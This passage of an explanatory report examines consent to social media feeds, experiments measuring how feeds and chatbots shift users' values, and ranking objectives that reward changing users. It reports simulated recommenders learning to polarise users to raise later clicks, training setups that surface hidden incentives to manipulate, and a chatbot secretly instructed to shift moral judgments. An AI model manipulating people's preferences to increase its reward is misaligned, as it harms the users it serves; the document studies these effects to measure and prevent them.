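*Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) describes an experiment that measured this conflict. The paper defines addiction as a combination of habit formation, in which use today increases use later, and self-control problems, in which people plan to cut down and then don't. In 2020 the researchers recruited about 2,000 American adults, who installed an app that recorded their time on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

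To test for habit, the researchers offered a randomly chosen group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. The group cut its use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Six weeks after the payments ended, its members still used the apps 12 minutes a day less than the control group.

To test for self-control problems, the researchers let some participants set a daily limit for each app, which took effect the following day. Without being paid to, 89% set limits, and the group's use fell by 22 minutes a day, or 16%, over twelve weeks. On average, participants would have paid $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks. People who always followed their own plans would have no reason to pay for limits, so this willingness to pay is good evidence that participants expected to break theirs.

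Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimated that self-control problems, made worse by habit, accounted for 31% of use, or 48 minutes a day. The estimate was less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%. About 42% of participants did not want to change how long they used their phones. It would therefore be wrong to treat everyone's use as compulsive, or to treat all of it as consent.

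The experiment has limitations. Its participants volunteered through Facebook advertisements, the researchers guided them through setting their limits, and feeds in 2020 had far less short video than they do now. The study measured time without separating ranked feeds from messages or ordinary browsing, and it did not measure whether anyone's values had changed. It does show that what people do in the moment can differ greatly from what they would have authorised the day before. If Ruth's clicks can't be relied on to show how long she wants to spend, they are a poor basis for saying that she has agreed to have her values changed.

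### When the chooser changes

So far, Ruth's wants have stayed the same and she has only failed to act on them. Consent is harder to rely on if the feed changes what she wants, because then it isn't clear whose agreement should count. Three philosophers have worked on parts of this problem.

In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. The fox has an adaptive preference, one that has adjusted to what is available without the fox noticing. Elster distinguished this from learning by asking what would happen if the missing option became available. A man who has lived in both the city and the country, and prefers the city, will still prefer it when he is free to move to the country. The fox would probably want the grapes again if it could reach them.

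A platform could test a user's approval before relying on it. Suppose Ruth's feed stops showing her paintings, and after a year she says she doesn't miss them. The company could put the museum's posts back for a few weeks. If her interest returns, her indifference had adapted to what the feed supplied. If it doesn't, she may have learned something about her tastes, though a long habit could produce the same result. Ruth's case also differs from the fable because nobody has put paintings out of her reach. She could search for them, but someone who has stopped thinking of paintings is unlikely to.

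L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) is about choices that people cannot properly evaluate beforehand. Some experiences teach a person something that no description could, and some also change what the person cares about most. In Paul's best-known example, you are offered the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have accepted say that it is wonderful and that you can't understand it as a human. Their reports are hard to use because becoming vampires also made them enjoy being vampires. Paul concludes that people facing such a choice cannot simply compare how good the two lives would be for them, but they can still decide whether they want to discover what the new life is like and who they would become.

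Most feeds probably change people far less than this. More importantly, Ruth is never offered the change as a choice. A parent-to-be or a prospective vampire at least knows they face a big decision. Ruth gets thousands of small selections, none of which would transform anyone on its own, and she was formally asked to agree only when she signed up and had nothing to judge by.

Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), proposed a way to decide anyway. A person should value each option by a weighted average of how good it is according to their past, present and future selves, where the future selves are the ones that the option would produce. Leaving out past selves for simplicity, the value of a feed to Ruth is

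V(feed) = (1 − w) · now(feed) + w · later(feed)

where "now" is her present rating, "later" is the rating by the person that feed would make her, and w is the weight she gives to that later person. With invented ratings out of ten, the choice might look like this:

| Feed | Rating by Ruth now | Rating by the Ruth it would produce |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly fitness videos | 4 | 9 |
| Mostly posts from friends | 7 | 8 |

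With equal weights, the fitness feed scores 6.5 and the friends feed 7.5. The fitness feed scores higher only if the later self gets more than three quarters of the weight. Pettigrew leaves people considerable freedom to choose the weights, which seems right for a person planning her own life.

It would be a bad rule for a company, because the company can influence the second column. If later approval were enough to justify the influence, a platform could earn permission by changing people until they approved, and the more completely it changed them, the better its permission would look. In the table, each later Ruth is pleased with the feed that shaped her. A survey a year from now would find her satisfied in either case, so the company could not tell from her satisfaction which feed had served her better.

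Later approval is still some evidence that a change was good, since people who have learned or matured also approve of how they changed. But it needs support from evidence that the feed did not produce, such as what Ruth said she wanted at the start, whether she still approves after a few weeks with a different feed, and how similar people fared with other feeds.

### Other people's choices

All of this assumes that Ruth chooses alone. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) tested how a platform's value changes when other people's use can change too. They ran experiments with more than 1,000 American college students. A price set independently of each student's answer decided whether a deal went ahead, so students did best by stating their true value.

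The researchers first asked active users how much they would have to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. The average was $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram. They then asked how much the users would need if all the other participating students at the same university had also been asked to deactivate for money, and the averages fell to $39 and $37. Finally, they asked how much the students would pay, or need to be paid, to have all the participants deactivate, including themselves. On average, TikTok users would pay $24 and Instagram users would pay $6. Of the TikTok users, 60% would pay something, as would 46% of the Instagram users.

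The difference comes from the harm of being left out. In the researchers' model, the value of a product's existence to a user is the value of having it while others do, plus the (often negative) value, n, of being without it while others have it. For TikTok, −$24 = $55 + n, so n is about −$79. On these averages, being without TikTok for four weeks while others used it was $79 worse than nobody having it. When asked why they used a product they wished did not exist, students most often mentioned the fear of missing out.

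The results come from a particular group, since only 57% of those who started the TikTok survey and 46% of those who started the Instagram survey chose to take part in the deactivation study, and women were overrepresented. Participants thought there was only about a 45% chance that the joint Instagram deactivation would happen, but those who thought it more likely valued the platform's existence even less. The researchers also ran the experiment with map apps, which students still valued when everyone would lose them, so a general dislike of technology doesn't explain the result.

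The finding means that a person can freely and rationally choose a service and still wish it weren't available to anyone. Her use shows that joining is better than being the one who stays out, but not that she endorses the arrangement. A later policy summary, *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), singles out for regulation the design features that raise demand by making life worse for non-users.

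The experiment was about whole platforms, whereas Ruth can often refuse personalised ranking while keeping her account and her friends. This weakens the trap but doesn't remove it. If the other members of her running club get their idea of a respectable time from their feeds, she will encounter that standard on Sunday mornings whatever settings she has chosen. Her refusal doesn't change how feeds affect the other members, who can't consent on her behalf to the influence that reaches her through them.

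### Why consent is still worth having

None of these limits justifies handing Ruth's feed to somebody with better judgement. She may want a life full of running, and her sister may think this a waste. A regulator who agreed with her sister would have no special authority to impose that view. People disagree about what makes a life good, and consent lets them live together without settling the matter. Solove warns that if the law overrode every choice affected by bias, pressure or ignorance, people would rarely be free to decide anything. His warning applies even more to values, because other people have influenced everyone's values.

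Consent also has a practical advantage over regulation, because Ruth can refuse today without proving harm or persuading a majority. A notice may be useful to her even if it doesn't produce informed agreement. Susser (2019), in *Notice After Notice-and-Consent*, argues for keeping privacy disclosures even where they no longer serve as a basis for consent, because they are among the few established sources of transparency and support the agency people do have.

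Consent can be stronger when people give it before temptation arises. Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast before they reached the Sirens and told them to ignore his later orders. Allcott and colleagues tested a similar kind of commitment with limits that participants set on their own app use. On reaching a limit, some participants could override it at once, some had to wait two, five or twenty minutes, and some could not extend it at all. The delay is meant to help because temptation may fade quickly, so a person deciding about ten minutes from now chooses more as she would have in advance. A rigid limit can trap people in a bad plan and lead them to abandon the tool, but most limits built into phones are too weak because they allow an immediate override.

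Ruth could make the same kind of commitment about content. She might cap fitness posts at a fifth of her feed, with any decrease in the cap taking effect immediately and any increase the next day. The cap should lapse after some months unless she renews it. Otherwise her earlier choice would still bind her when she may have good reasons to disagree with it.

Cooling-off periods suit larger decisions. Solove recommends warnings and other measures that slow people down when the risks are high. A company running a feed could wait a week after Ruth agrees before using a new and revealing signal, such as how long she pauses over photographs of bodies, and let her cancel in the meantime.

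Repeated review deals with gradual change in a way that a single agreement at sign-up cannot. Once or twice a year, when Ruth isn't scrolling, the platform could show her how the mix of her feed has changed and what she said she wanted last time. It could then let her try a different selection for a fortnight before she says what she wants now. The trial matters more than the question because it gives her something to compare with her usual feed. If she doesn't respond, the company should default to less profiling rather than treat her silence as approval. More frequent reviews would have the same problem as cookie banners.

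These measures help most when a person already suspects something is wrong. Allcott and colleagues found that participants consistently underestimated how much they would use the apps, and people who don't foresee a problem see no need for a limit. Someone whose standards have already shifted will set limits that suit the new standards.

### Children

Consent is weakest for children, and a better consent request does little to fix this. Ruth can judge the feed by views about health and friendship that she held before she opened the app, but a thirteen-year-old may be forming those views through the feed. Allcott and colleagues suggest that adolescents may not yet have settled preferences about how much social media is good for them, in which case a commitment device has no settled preference to help them follow. They also note that young people may form habits more easily and be less aware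 of their own self-control problems. Their experiment covered only adults, with an average age of 34, so these are reasonable inferences rather than findings about children.

For children, the law usually relies on a parent's consent. Where an online service relies on consent, the GDPR requires a parent's authorisation for children under 16, though countries may lower that age to 13. New York's SAFE for Kids Act requires parental consent before a platform serves algorithmically selected feeds to anyone under 18. Parents know their child better than a regulator does, and they have a recognised role in forming the child's values. But they rarely see the feed, know no more than Ruth does about how the system ranks it, and face the collective trap on their child's behalf. The American pledge Wait Until 8th addresses the collective trap. Parents promise not to give their child a smartphone before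 the end of eighth grade, and the promise takes effect only when at least ten families with children in the same grade have signed.

Other rules take the decision away from families. The EDPB holds that platforms should not subject children to behavioural advertising, and therefore should not ask them to choose between consenting and paying. Australia went much further in 2024, passing a law to ban children under 16 from major social platforms. Allcott and colleagues doubt that keeping young people off the platforms is clearly better than unregulated use, because some find entertainment there and friends they could not find locally. For the influence of ranking on values, the case for the narrower approach is stronger, because it lets children keep those friends without being profiled and does not depend on the child or the parent having assessed what years of profiling would do.

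### What to leave to consent

Consent is a good way to decide matters that Ruth can understand, try out and reverse, and that mainly affect her. These include whether a company may profile her at all, which topics she wants more or less of, which signals the system may use, and what limits she sets for herself when she is calm. Her refusal on these matters should be final, and she should not have to give a reason.

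A user's agreement should carry less weight than her refusal. Consent cannot make an effect acceptable when nobody has measured it, so the company needs evidence about the feed's influence before it asks. Some ranking objectives may be too risky to offer even if users would accept them, just as shops may sell unhealthy food but not tainted food. When effects spread through a club, a school or an electorate, the people who share them need to decide together. Because a feed can help produce its users' approval, someone who does not depend on that approval has to check the feed's effects on them.

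## How to measure whether a feed changes its users' values

Ruth cares more about running than she did a year ago. Her feed may have caused this, but so may her running club or a warning from her doctor. The part of the change that the feed caused is called an induced preference shift, or induced shift, and the same idea applies to values. Ruth can't report it, because she doesn't know how much she would care about running if she had seen a different feed, and her clicks don't reveal it either. Measuring it takes an experiment. Researchers have run several on working platforms, though almost all measured political attitudes rather than values.

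### Induced shift is a difference between two feeds

Suppose a survey asks people how much fitness matters to them, from 0 to 10. Let Y(A) be the answer Ruth would give after six months with feed A, and Y(B) the answer she would give after the same six months with feed B. The induced shift of feed A relative to feed B is

Induced shift = Y(A) − Y(B)

Ruth lives through those months only once, so nobody can observe both answers. But researchers can give feed A to one large group and feed B to another, choosing at random who gets which, and subtract one group's average from the other's. This yields the average induced shift, though not Ruth's own. With invented numbers, the averages might look like this:

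| Feed | At the start | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Current feed | 5.8 | 6.4 |
| Posts by date from followed accounts | 5.8 | 6.1 |
| Current feed with fewer fitness posts | 5.8 | 5.6 |

People with the current feed moved by 0.6, but the feed did not necessarily cause all of that. People with the date-ordered feed moved by 0.3 over the same months, perhaps because summer was coming. The induced shift of the current feed is 0.3 relative to the date-ordered feed and 0.8 relative to the feed with fewer fitness posts.

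No feed is a neutral baseline, not even one in date order, and people who leave the app fill the time with something else that influences them. A result therefore means little unless the reader knows what the feed was compared with. The right comparison depends on the question. An auditor can test the effect of profiling by comparing the current feed with a non-profiled one. The company can test the effect of one ranking weight by changing only that weight, and researchers can test the effect of the whole platform by paying some users to leave it for a while.

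### Choosing an outcome

Most feed experiments measure affective polarization, the gap between people's warmth towards their own political side and towards the other. Surveys usually record warmth on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Warmth is an attitude towards groups of people, and someone can come to dislike the other party more without changing their view of what matters in life.

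Researchers have questionnaires for measuring values, including ones based on Schwartz's 19 values, but have rarely used them to look for change. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) surveyed participants' personal values before an experiment on X but left those questions out of the final survey, so their data cannot show whether a week of a different feed changed anyone's values.

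A trial of Ruth's feed should repeat the values questions at the end. Some of them should force a choice, such as whether she would skip a training session to see a friend, because people who rate one thing at a time can call everything important. Recording what she does away from the app would also help, as would asking whether she endorses any change once she has seen how the feed selected its posts.

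Researchers should choose which outcomes to test before they see any results. If a feed had no effect on ten unrelated outcomes, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one passed the usual 5% test for statistical significance. Beknazar-Yuzbashev (2024), in *Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, registered ten primary outcomes for a large trial about a week before the first feeds changed. Readers can therefore see the outcomes that showed no effect as well as those that did.

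### Choosing a comparison feed

During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users from the ranked feed to date order. The users saw a different mix of political content and engaged less, but the researchers detected no effect on polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments that removed reshared posts, or showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, found no effect on polarization either. From these results, ranking seemed to have little political influence.

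The date-order experiment only switched the algorithm off, but Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues also switched one on in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 active American users of X to the algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks, without X's involvement. Before the trial, 24% had been using the chronological feed.

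Among people who had started without the algorithm, switching it on moved an index of views on policy and current news 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The switch also made them 7.4 percentage points less likely to view the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favorably. Among people who had started on the algorithm, switching it off changed none of these views. Affective polarization did not change detectably in either direction.

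The accounts people follow may explain the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, the algorithm showed 58% fewer posts from news organisations and 27% more from political activists. People who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists, while people who switched it off kept following the same accounts. By the end of the trial, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was 9 percentage points higher for people who had switched to the algorithm than for people who had stayed with the chronological feed. Switching back would therefore not have restored the feed they had before.

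This part of the evidence comes from a smaller group who ran a browser extension, and Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose date order may differ in ways the study did not measure, such as a desire for control. *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, from a later trial called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, suggests instead that the 2020 results were null because Meta's experiments tested the wrong changes, such as showing more posts from the other side rather than posts that could bridge the divide. Both explanations could be right.

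An auditor who switches off a user's ranked feed after five years measures only the effect of switching it off, which may be close to zero even if the feed changed the user a great deal over those years. A better test would assign new users to different feeds on the day they join, before the algorithm has influenced whom they follow.

### Randomising

In Gauthier and colleagues' sample, people who had chosen the chronological feed were older, more likely to have a college education and more likely to use X for serious news than people on the algorithmic feed. Random assignment balances such differences on average, including unmeasured ones.

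A platform can randomise easily because it controls the feed, but outsiders need another method. In an experiment published in *Science* in 2025, Piccardi and colleagues built a browser extension that intercepted the "For You" feed on X and reordered it before the user saw it. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as partisan animosity and support for undemocratic practices, and flagged posts that expressed at least four.

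The researchers recruited Democrats and Republicans in the summer of 2024, and 1,256 completed the study. After three days with an unchanged feed, participants spent seven days in one of two parallel trials, each with its own control group. In one, the extension pushed flagged posts far down the feed, and participants' warmth towards the other party rose by 2.11 degrees relative to the control group (95% confidence interval 0.15 to 4.06). In the other, the extension added flagged posts, and warmth fell by 2.48 degrees (0.17 to 4.79). Because the two effects were opposite and similar in size, chance is a less likely explanation, although both intervals come close to zero.

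Participants who can guess what a trial is for may give the answers they think the researchers want. This does not seem to have been a serious problem here, as 74% said the extension had no effect on their experience and the others guessed changes that the researchers had not made. The control group should also experience every side effect of the method. In the trial that Beknazar-Yuzbashev registered, the research server handled every participant's feed and returned it after the same half-second delay, whether or not it had changed anything.

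### Following people for long enough

Some of a feed's effects fade quickly. In Piccardi and colleagues' trial, participants who saw fewer flagged posts reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, but the researchers found no detectable difference in emotions in the survey afterward. Values are lasting by definition, so a week is too short to establish that a feed has changed them.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) describes the longest of these trials. The team used a browser extension to change the feeds of American desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025, a period that included a presidential election. They randomly assigned each person to the platforms' own ranking or to one of five alternative rankers, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. Several of the alternatives drew on bridging-based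 ranking, which favours items approved by people who usually disagree.

The table gives the effect of each ranker relative to the control group. Polarization and experience are in standard deviations, and time is in minutes per day. A dagger marks results significant at the 5% level.

| What the ranker did | Affective polarization | Reported experience | Time on Facebook | Time on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
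| Moved constructive posts and comments up | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Did the same and moved toxic ones down | −0.042† | −0.016 | −0.37† | +0.48† |
| Replaced political posts with ones that challenge party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064† | −0.46† | +0.36† |
| Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51† |
| Added news from 95 reliable outlets | −0.044† | −0.068† | −0.38† | +0.19 |
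| All five together | −0.027† | −0.038† | −0.37† | +0.32† |

Overall, affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations. On the thermometer, the gap between the parties narrowed by about 1.5 degrees from an average of about 40, a change significant only at the 10% level. Stray, Baker and colleagues compare this with the 2.1 degrees in Piccardi and colleagues' trial, but that figure covers only warmth towards the other party. Part of the 1.5-degree narrowing seems to have come from people feeling cooler towards their own party, which not every user would welcome.

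People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, mainly with the rankers that added news or challenged stereotypes. The researchers found no effect on well-being, news knowledge, empathy with the other party, support for partisan violence or beliefs about the other side's support for it. Surprisingly, even the ranker that added news did not improve news knowledge.

Time spent fell on Facebook and Reddit and rose on X, and the researchers say they don't know why. The reported combined rise of 0.32 minutes on X may describe only the first two rankers rather than all five. The combined figures for time almost exactly match those the supplement gives for the first two rankers alone, and a plain average of the five separate estimates for X is only about 0.13 minutes.

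The paper's headline figure is 9,386 participants, but its six groups add up to 9,709 (2,729 people in the control group and between 1,312 and 1,444 for each ranker). The larger number includes everyone whose extension supplied data, while the smaller includes only those who also completed the first survey. The polarization result is based on fewer people still, because only 53% completed a follow-up survey. Dropout was similar across the groups, so it probably did not create the result, but people who stay in a study for months may respond differently from those who leave.

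Six months is long enough for the novelty of a new feed to wear off. But the Prosocial Ranking Challenge announcement goes beyond the evidence when it calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding", because the final survey took place while the altered feeds were still running. To find out whether a change lasts, researchers could return everyone to the same feed and survey them again some months later. Any difference that remained would be much better evidence of a change in values.

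### How many people a trial needs

Effects this small are hard to distinguish from chance. For two equal groups, the number of people needed in each is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

Here d is the effect in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from testing at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from wanting an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. For an effect of 0.03, n is 2 × 7.84 / 0.0009, or about 17,400 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.12, like the one Gauthier and colleagues found, would take about 1,100 per group.

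Researchers need fewer participants if they ask everyone the same question before the trial, because most of the variation in people's final answers comes from differences that existed before it. If the first and final answers have a correlation of r, researchers can multiply the required sample size, n, by 1 − r². With a correlation of 0.8, this factor is 0.36, which reduces n from 17,400 to about 6,300 people per group.

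These are the people who must answer the final survey. If only 53% of participants do, as in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, researchers need to start with about 11,900 per group. Stray, Baker and colleagues screened over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment to obtain their sample. Their extension did not work on phones, where most people use social media, so it changed only part of what participants saw. If a trial changes only half of what people see, and this halves the effect, it needs four times as many participants.

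With all five rankers combined, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a fall in polarization of about 0.034 standard deviations. For a single ranker, the fall had to be about 0.05 standard deviations to have the same chance of being detected, and all five estimates in the table are smaller than that. The three rankers without a statistically significant effect may therefore have worked as well as the other two.

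A trial of this size is a major undertaking for academics, but a large platform could enrol the same number of people from a tiny fraction of its users and could include their phone use. Cost is therefore a poor reason for a company never to have measured whether its feed changes what people care about.

### What trials of individual users miss

An average can hide very different outcomes. A shift of 0.03 standard deviations could mean that everyone moved by that much, or that 3% of people moved by a full standard deviation and nobody else moved at all. The second case would matter far more if the 3% were teenagers who had begun to judge themselves by their weight. An auditor should therefore choose in advance which vulnerable groups to examine separately and recruit enough people from each, because a sample just large enough to measure the overall average is too small to measure each group's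 average as precisely.

These trials also change one person's feed without changing everyone else's, so they miss any influence that reaches Ruth through her running club or through what creators choose to make. A change for all users would affect the club and the creators too. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team expects the depolarizing effects to be larger in that case, because less polarized people share less polarizing material and politicians and journalists would adapt to the new ranking. That is plausible, but creators might also learn to imitate constructive posts without being constructive.

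Researchers could capture some of these effects by assigning everyone in a community, such as a school or town, to the same feed. Members of a community resemble one another, so such a trial needs many communities and more people in total than one that assigns people individually. It would still miss most of how creators respond, because they usually write for a national or worldwide audience.

### Evidence from chat assistants

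Research on chat assistants has come closer to measuring values. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, from one week of December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, which gave the team access to data that outsiders rarely get.

Researchers used a classifier to look for "value judgment distortion potential", which arises when users leave moral judgments to the assistant. A user might ask whether they are a good person, or whether their partner is abusive, and accept the verdict without further thought. The classifier rated 7,883 conversations, about 0.5% of the total, as moderate or severe. Severe cases made up less than 0.1% of all conversations. Users nearly always asked for these verdicts and rarely disputed them.

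None of this measures induced shift. Sharma and colleagues detected no conversation in that week's sample in which a user's value judgments had actually become distorted, but their method could find one only if the user recognised the problem and mentioned it in the same conversation. The classifier was also fairly coarse. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels.

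The study gives a reason to distrust user satisfaction as a measure. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, so a company that monitored only ratings would not have noticed a problem.

Experiments can get closer to cause and effect. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (2026) is unusual because it measured values directly. In the study, 200 American adults considered real dilemmas that set personal values against social ones, and answered a standard values questionnaire several times. Those who discussed the dilemmas with a language model temporarily gave more priority to personal values than those who only read considerations written by an AI. The result held for all three models tested. Discussion took longer than reading, so the extra time spent thinking may explain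 part of the difference.

Deliberate persuasion may have longer-lasting effects. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked 53 young adults in Hong Kong to rate, on a nine-point scale, the immorality of acts such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative. Participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot secretly instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that avoided moral topics. When the first chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0, and was 6.8 two weeks later. When it argued for strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4, and was 4.7 two weeks later. Ratings of the acts discussed with the second chatbot hardly changed, and participants found the two chatbots equally convincing.

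These results are harder to interpret because the chatbot nearly always argued towards the middle of the scale, where extreme answers tend to drift anyway when people answer the same question twice. The control acts would reveal little of this drift because their average rating started near the middle. Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule out drift as the explanation, but randomizing which way the chatbot argued would have been more convincing. Judging one act more leniently is also a smaller change than adopting a new value, and most assistants are not instructed to change anyone's morals.

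Longer studies need a comparison group even more. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, participants in every experimental group felt closer to the model and told it more about themselves as the sessions went on. Researchers who had followed only the users of a personalised model might have attributed the change to personalisation when it came from repeated use.

According to *Long-term Measurements* (2026), controlled trials of chatbots typically last only weeks. Nobody yet knows whether a temporary shift like the one in *Deflecting the Value Compass* fades as people get used to an assistant or builds up over years of asking it what to do.

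## How to limit what the ranking system is rewarded for

Trials can detect an induced shift only after a feed has caused it. A company can act earlier by changing the ranking system's objective, the quantity that its engineers build it to maximise. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* explains why that quantity is usually engagement. Platforms sell advertising, so they need to keep people entertained, but that aim is too broad to determine which post to show a particular person next, so they use predicted clicks and likes to choose.

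A system rewarded for engagement can increase its reward by changing what Ruth likes, as well as by finding what she already likes. How much changing her tastes increases the reward depends on how far into the future the reward counts her engagement.

### Why changing the user can pay

Suppose Ruth's feed shows her one item in each of six rounds, and every item is either calm or divisive (the numbers are invented). A calm item gets 0.6 clicks on average. A divisive item gets 0.5 at first, but each one she sees raises that average by 0.1, up to 0.9.

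| Items shown | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 | Round 6 | Total clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 3.6 |
| Divisive | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 4.4 |

A short-sighted system, whose reward covers only the next click, shows Ruth a calm item because it earns 0.6 and a divisive one earns 0.5. The calm item doesn't change Ruth, so the system makes the same choice every round and earns 3.6 in total. A planner, whose reward covers all six rounds, shows only divisive items. It earns less in the first round but 4.4 in total. This strategy earns more only over four or more rounds, because over three rounds both kinds of item earn 1.8. Nobody has to intend the change in Ruth, because the planner can learn the strategy from data in which people who saw divisive items early clicked more later.

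Engineers can build such a planner with reinforcement learning, which trains software by trial and error to maximise its total reward over a sequence of actions. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, warned that a recommender trained this way could learn to manipulate people's opinions to increase later engagement. They called this user tampering and looked for it in a simulation. Their system recommended 30 political articles in a row to each of five simulated users, choosing a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source each time. An article from the opposing side made a simulated partisan user more likely to click on their own side's articles afterwards.

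In roughly the first quarter of a session, the trained system identified which side a user was on. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the opposing side, which got few clicks but polarised the user. For the rest of the session it showed articles from the user's own side. A much cruder system, which chose at random for a third of the session and then stuck with the most successful source, got about as many clicks. Yet whenever the researchers repeated the training, the system learned the polarising strategy again.

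Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation shows that a system with a long horizon can find a polarising effect without instructions to look for it, and may exploit it even when a harmless strategy would do almost as well. They built this effect into the simulation, so their result is not evidence that real feeds polarise people in this way.

### Rewarding only the next response

The simplest remedy is to reward the system only for the response to the item it is showing. X's published score already works roughly this way, since it adds up predicted reactions to a single post. In the six-round example, this remedy is enough to keep the feed calm.

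Short-sighted training works as a remedy only if nothing else in the company selects for long-term results. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive hidden if a system could gain from some behaviour but, because of how it learns, doesn't pursue that gain. Short-sighted training hides the incentive to change users, but another part of the training process can lead the system to act on it. In their experiments, an outer program trained several short-sighted learners side by side and periodically replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In a simulated news feed, users' interests drifted earlier, faster and further with the outer program than without it.

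The same thing can happen in Ruth's feed. Suppose two versions of the ranking formula both have a short horizon, but one has a fault that makes it overrate divisive items. After six rounds, the faulty version has 4.4 clicks and the sound one has 3.6, so a program that selects the better performer will keep the faulty version. Companies do something similar by hand when they test two versions for several weeks and launch the one that brings more people back. A short horizon in the formula gives little protection if the company chooses the formula by its long-run results.

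Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving learners between separate groups of users, so that no learner could benefit from a change it had caused. This worked in their simplest test problems but failed in the simulated feed.

A short horizon also works only if the most clickable item now is not the one that changes people. If divisive items had started at 0.65 instead of 0.5, the short-sighted system would have chosen them in the first round and caused the whole rise without any planning. Some harms also appear only over a longer horizon. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give the example of clickbait, which gets a click today but later makes the user trust the feed less. A short-sighted system keeps serving clickbait even though a system that planned ahead would learn to stop. They report that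 avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

### Charging the system for the change

A company that wants the benefits of planning could subtract a penalty for changing people from the planner's reward. In the example, divisive items raise Ruth's click rate by 0.4. If the penalty is w times that rise, the planner's total for divisive items becomes 4.4 − 0.4w, which is less than the 3.6 for calm items when w exceeds 2.

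That weight works only for six rounds. Over thirty rounds, divisive items get 26 clicks and calm ones 18, so w would have to exceed 20. The extra clicks keep accumulating, so they eventually outweigh a one-time penalty. Applying the penalty in every round solves this. A divisive item gets at most 0.3 more clicks per round than a calm one, and the rise is 0.4, so with any weight above 0.75 the strategy lowers the system's total reward, however long it runs.

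In real systems, nobody knows how much a new feed will change people's preferences. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, proposed estimating the change before launch. They train a model on records of what past feeds showed and what people chose, then use it to simulate how preferences would develop under the new feed. They also define "safe shifts", which are changes they trust not to be especially harmful, and penalise the system for moving people away from them. One safe shift is no change. Another is the change that would occur if the feed showed items at random, which they treat as a rough picture of how people would develop without a recommender.

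In practice, the penalty works by adding reward. The system is rewarded for how engaging a user's choices are under her current preferences, her initial preferences, and the preferences she would have had with the random feed. The table gives totals for simulated users.

| System | By current preferences | By starting preferences | By random-feed preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
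| Planner, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Planner with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The planner without a penalty got the most engagement, but from choices that users' earlier selves would have found worthless. Adding the penalty reversed this, with a loss of engagement that Carroll and colleagues call slight. The drop was about 30% compared with the planner without the penalty, though only about 8% compared with the short-sighted system. The improvement in the last two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because the system was trained to increase those numbers.

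The method depends on how accurately the user is modelled. When the researchers trained an unpenalised planner on simulated behaviour, their model estimated its combined score at 7.17, but the true score was 3.36. The model still ranked the systems correctly, but a company relying on it would have seriously underestimated the damage.

The penalty also depends on which shifts are chosen as safe. Using a random feed as the baseline, for example, favours whatever creators post most. Any such penalty also counts welcome changes as harm, so the system would lose reward for leading Ruth to rowing. Penalties therefore make more sense for a few subjects on which a company should not influence people, such as party politics or body weight, than for everything in a feed.

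### Removing the incentive to change people

To avoid judging which changes are good, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, calculate the system's reward as if its actions had no effect on the "delicate" part of the world. They call a part delicate if it is hard to say what would be desirable there and easy to do harm by deliberately interfering. Their main example is a user's preferences.

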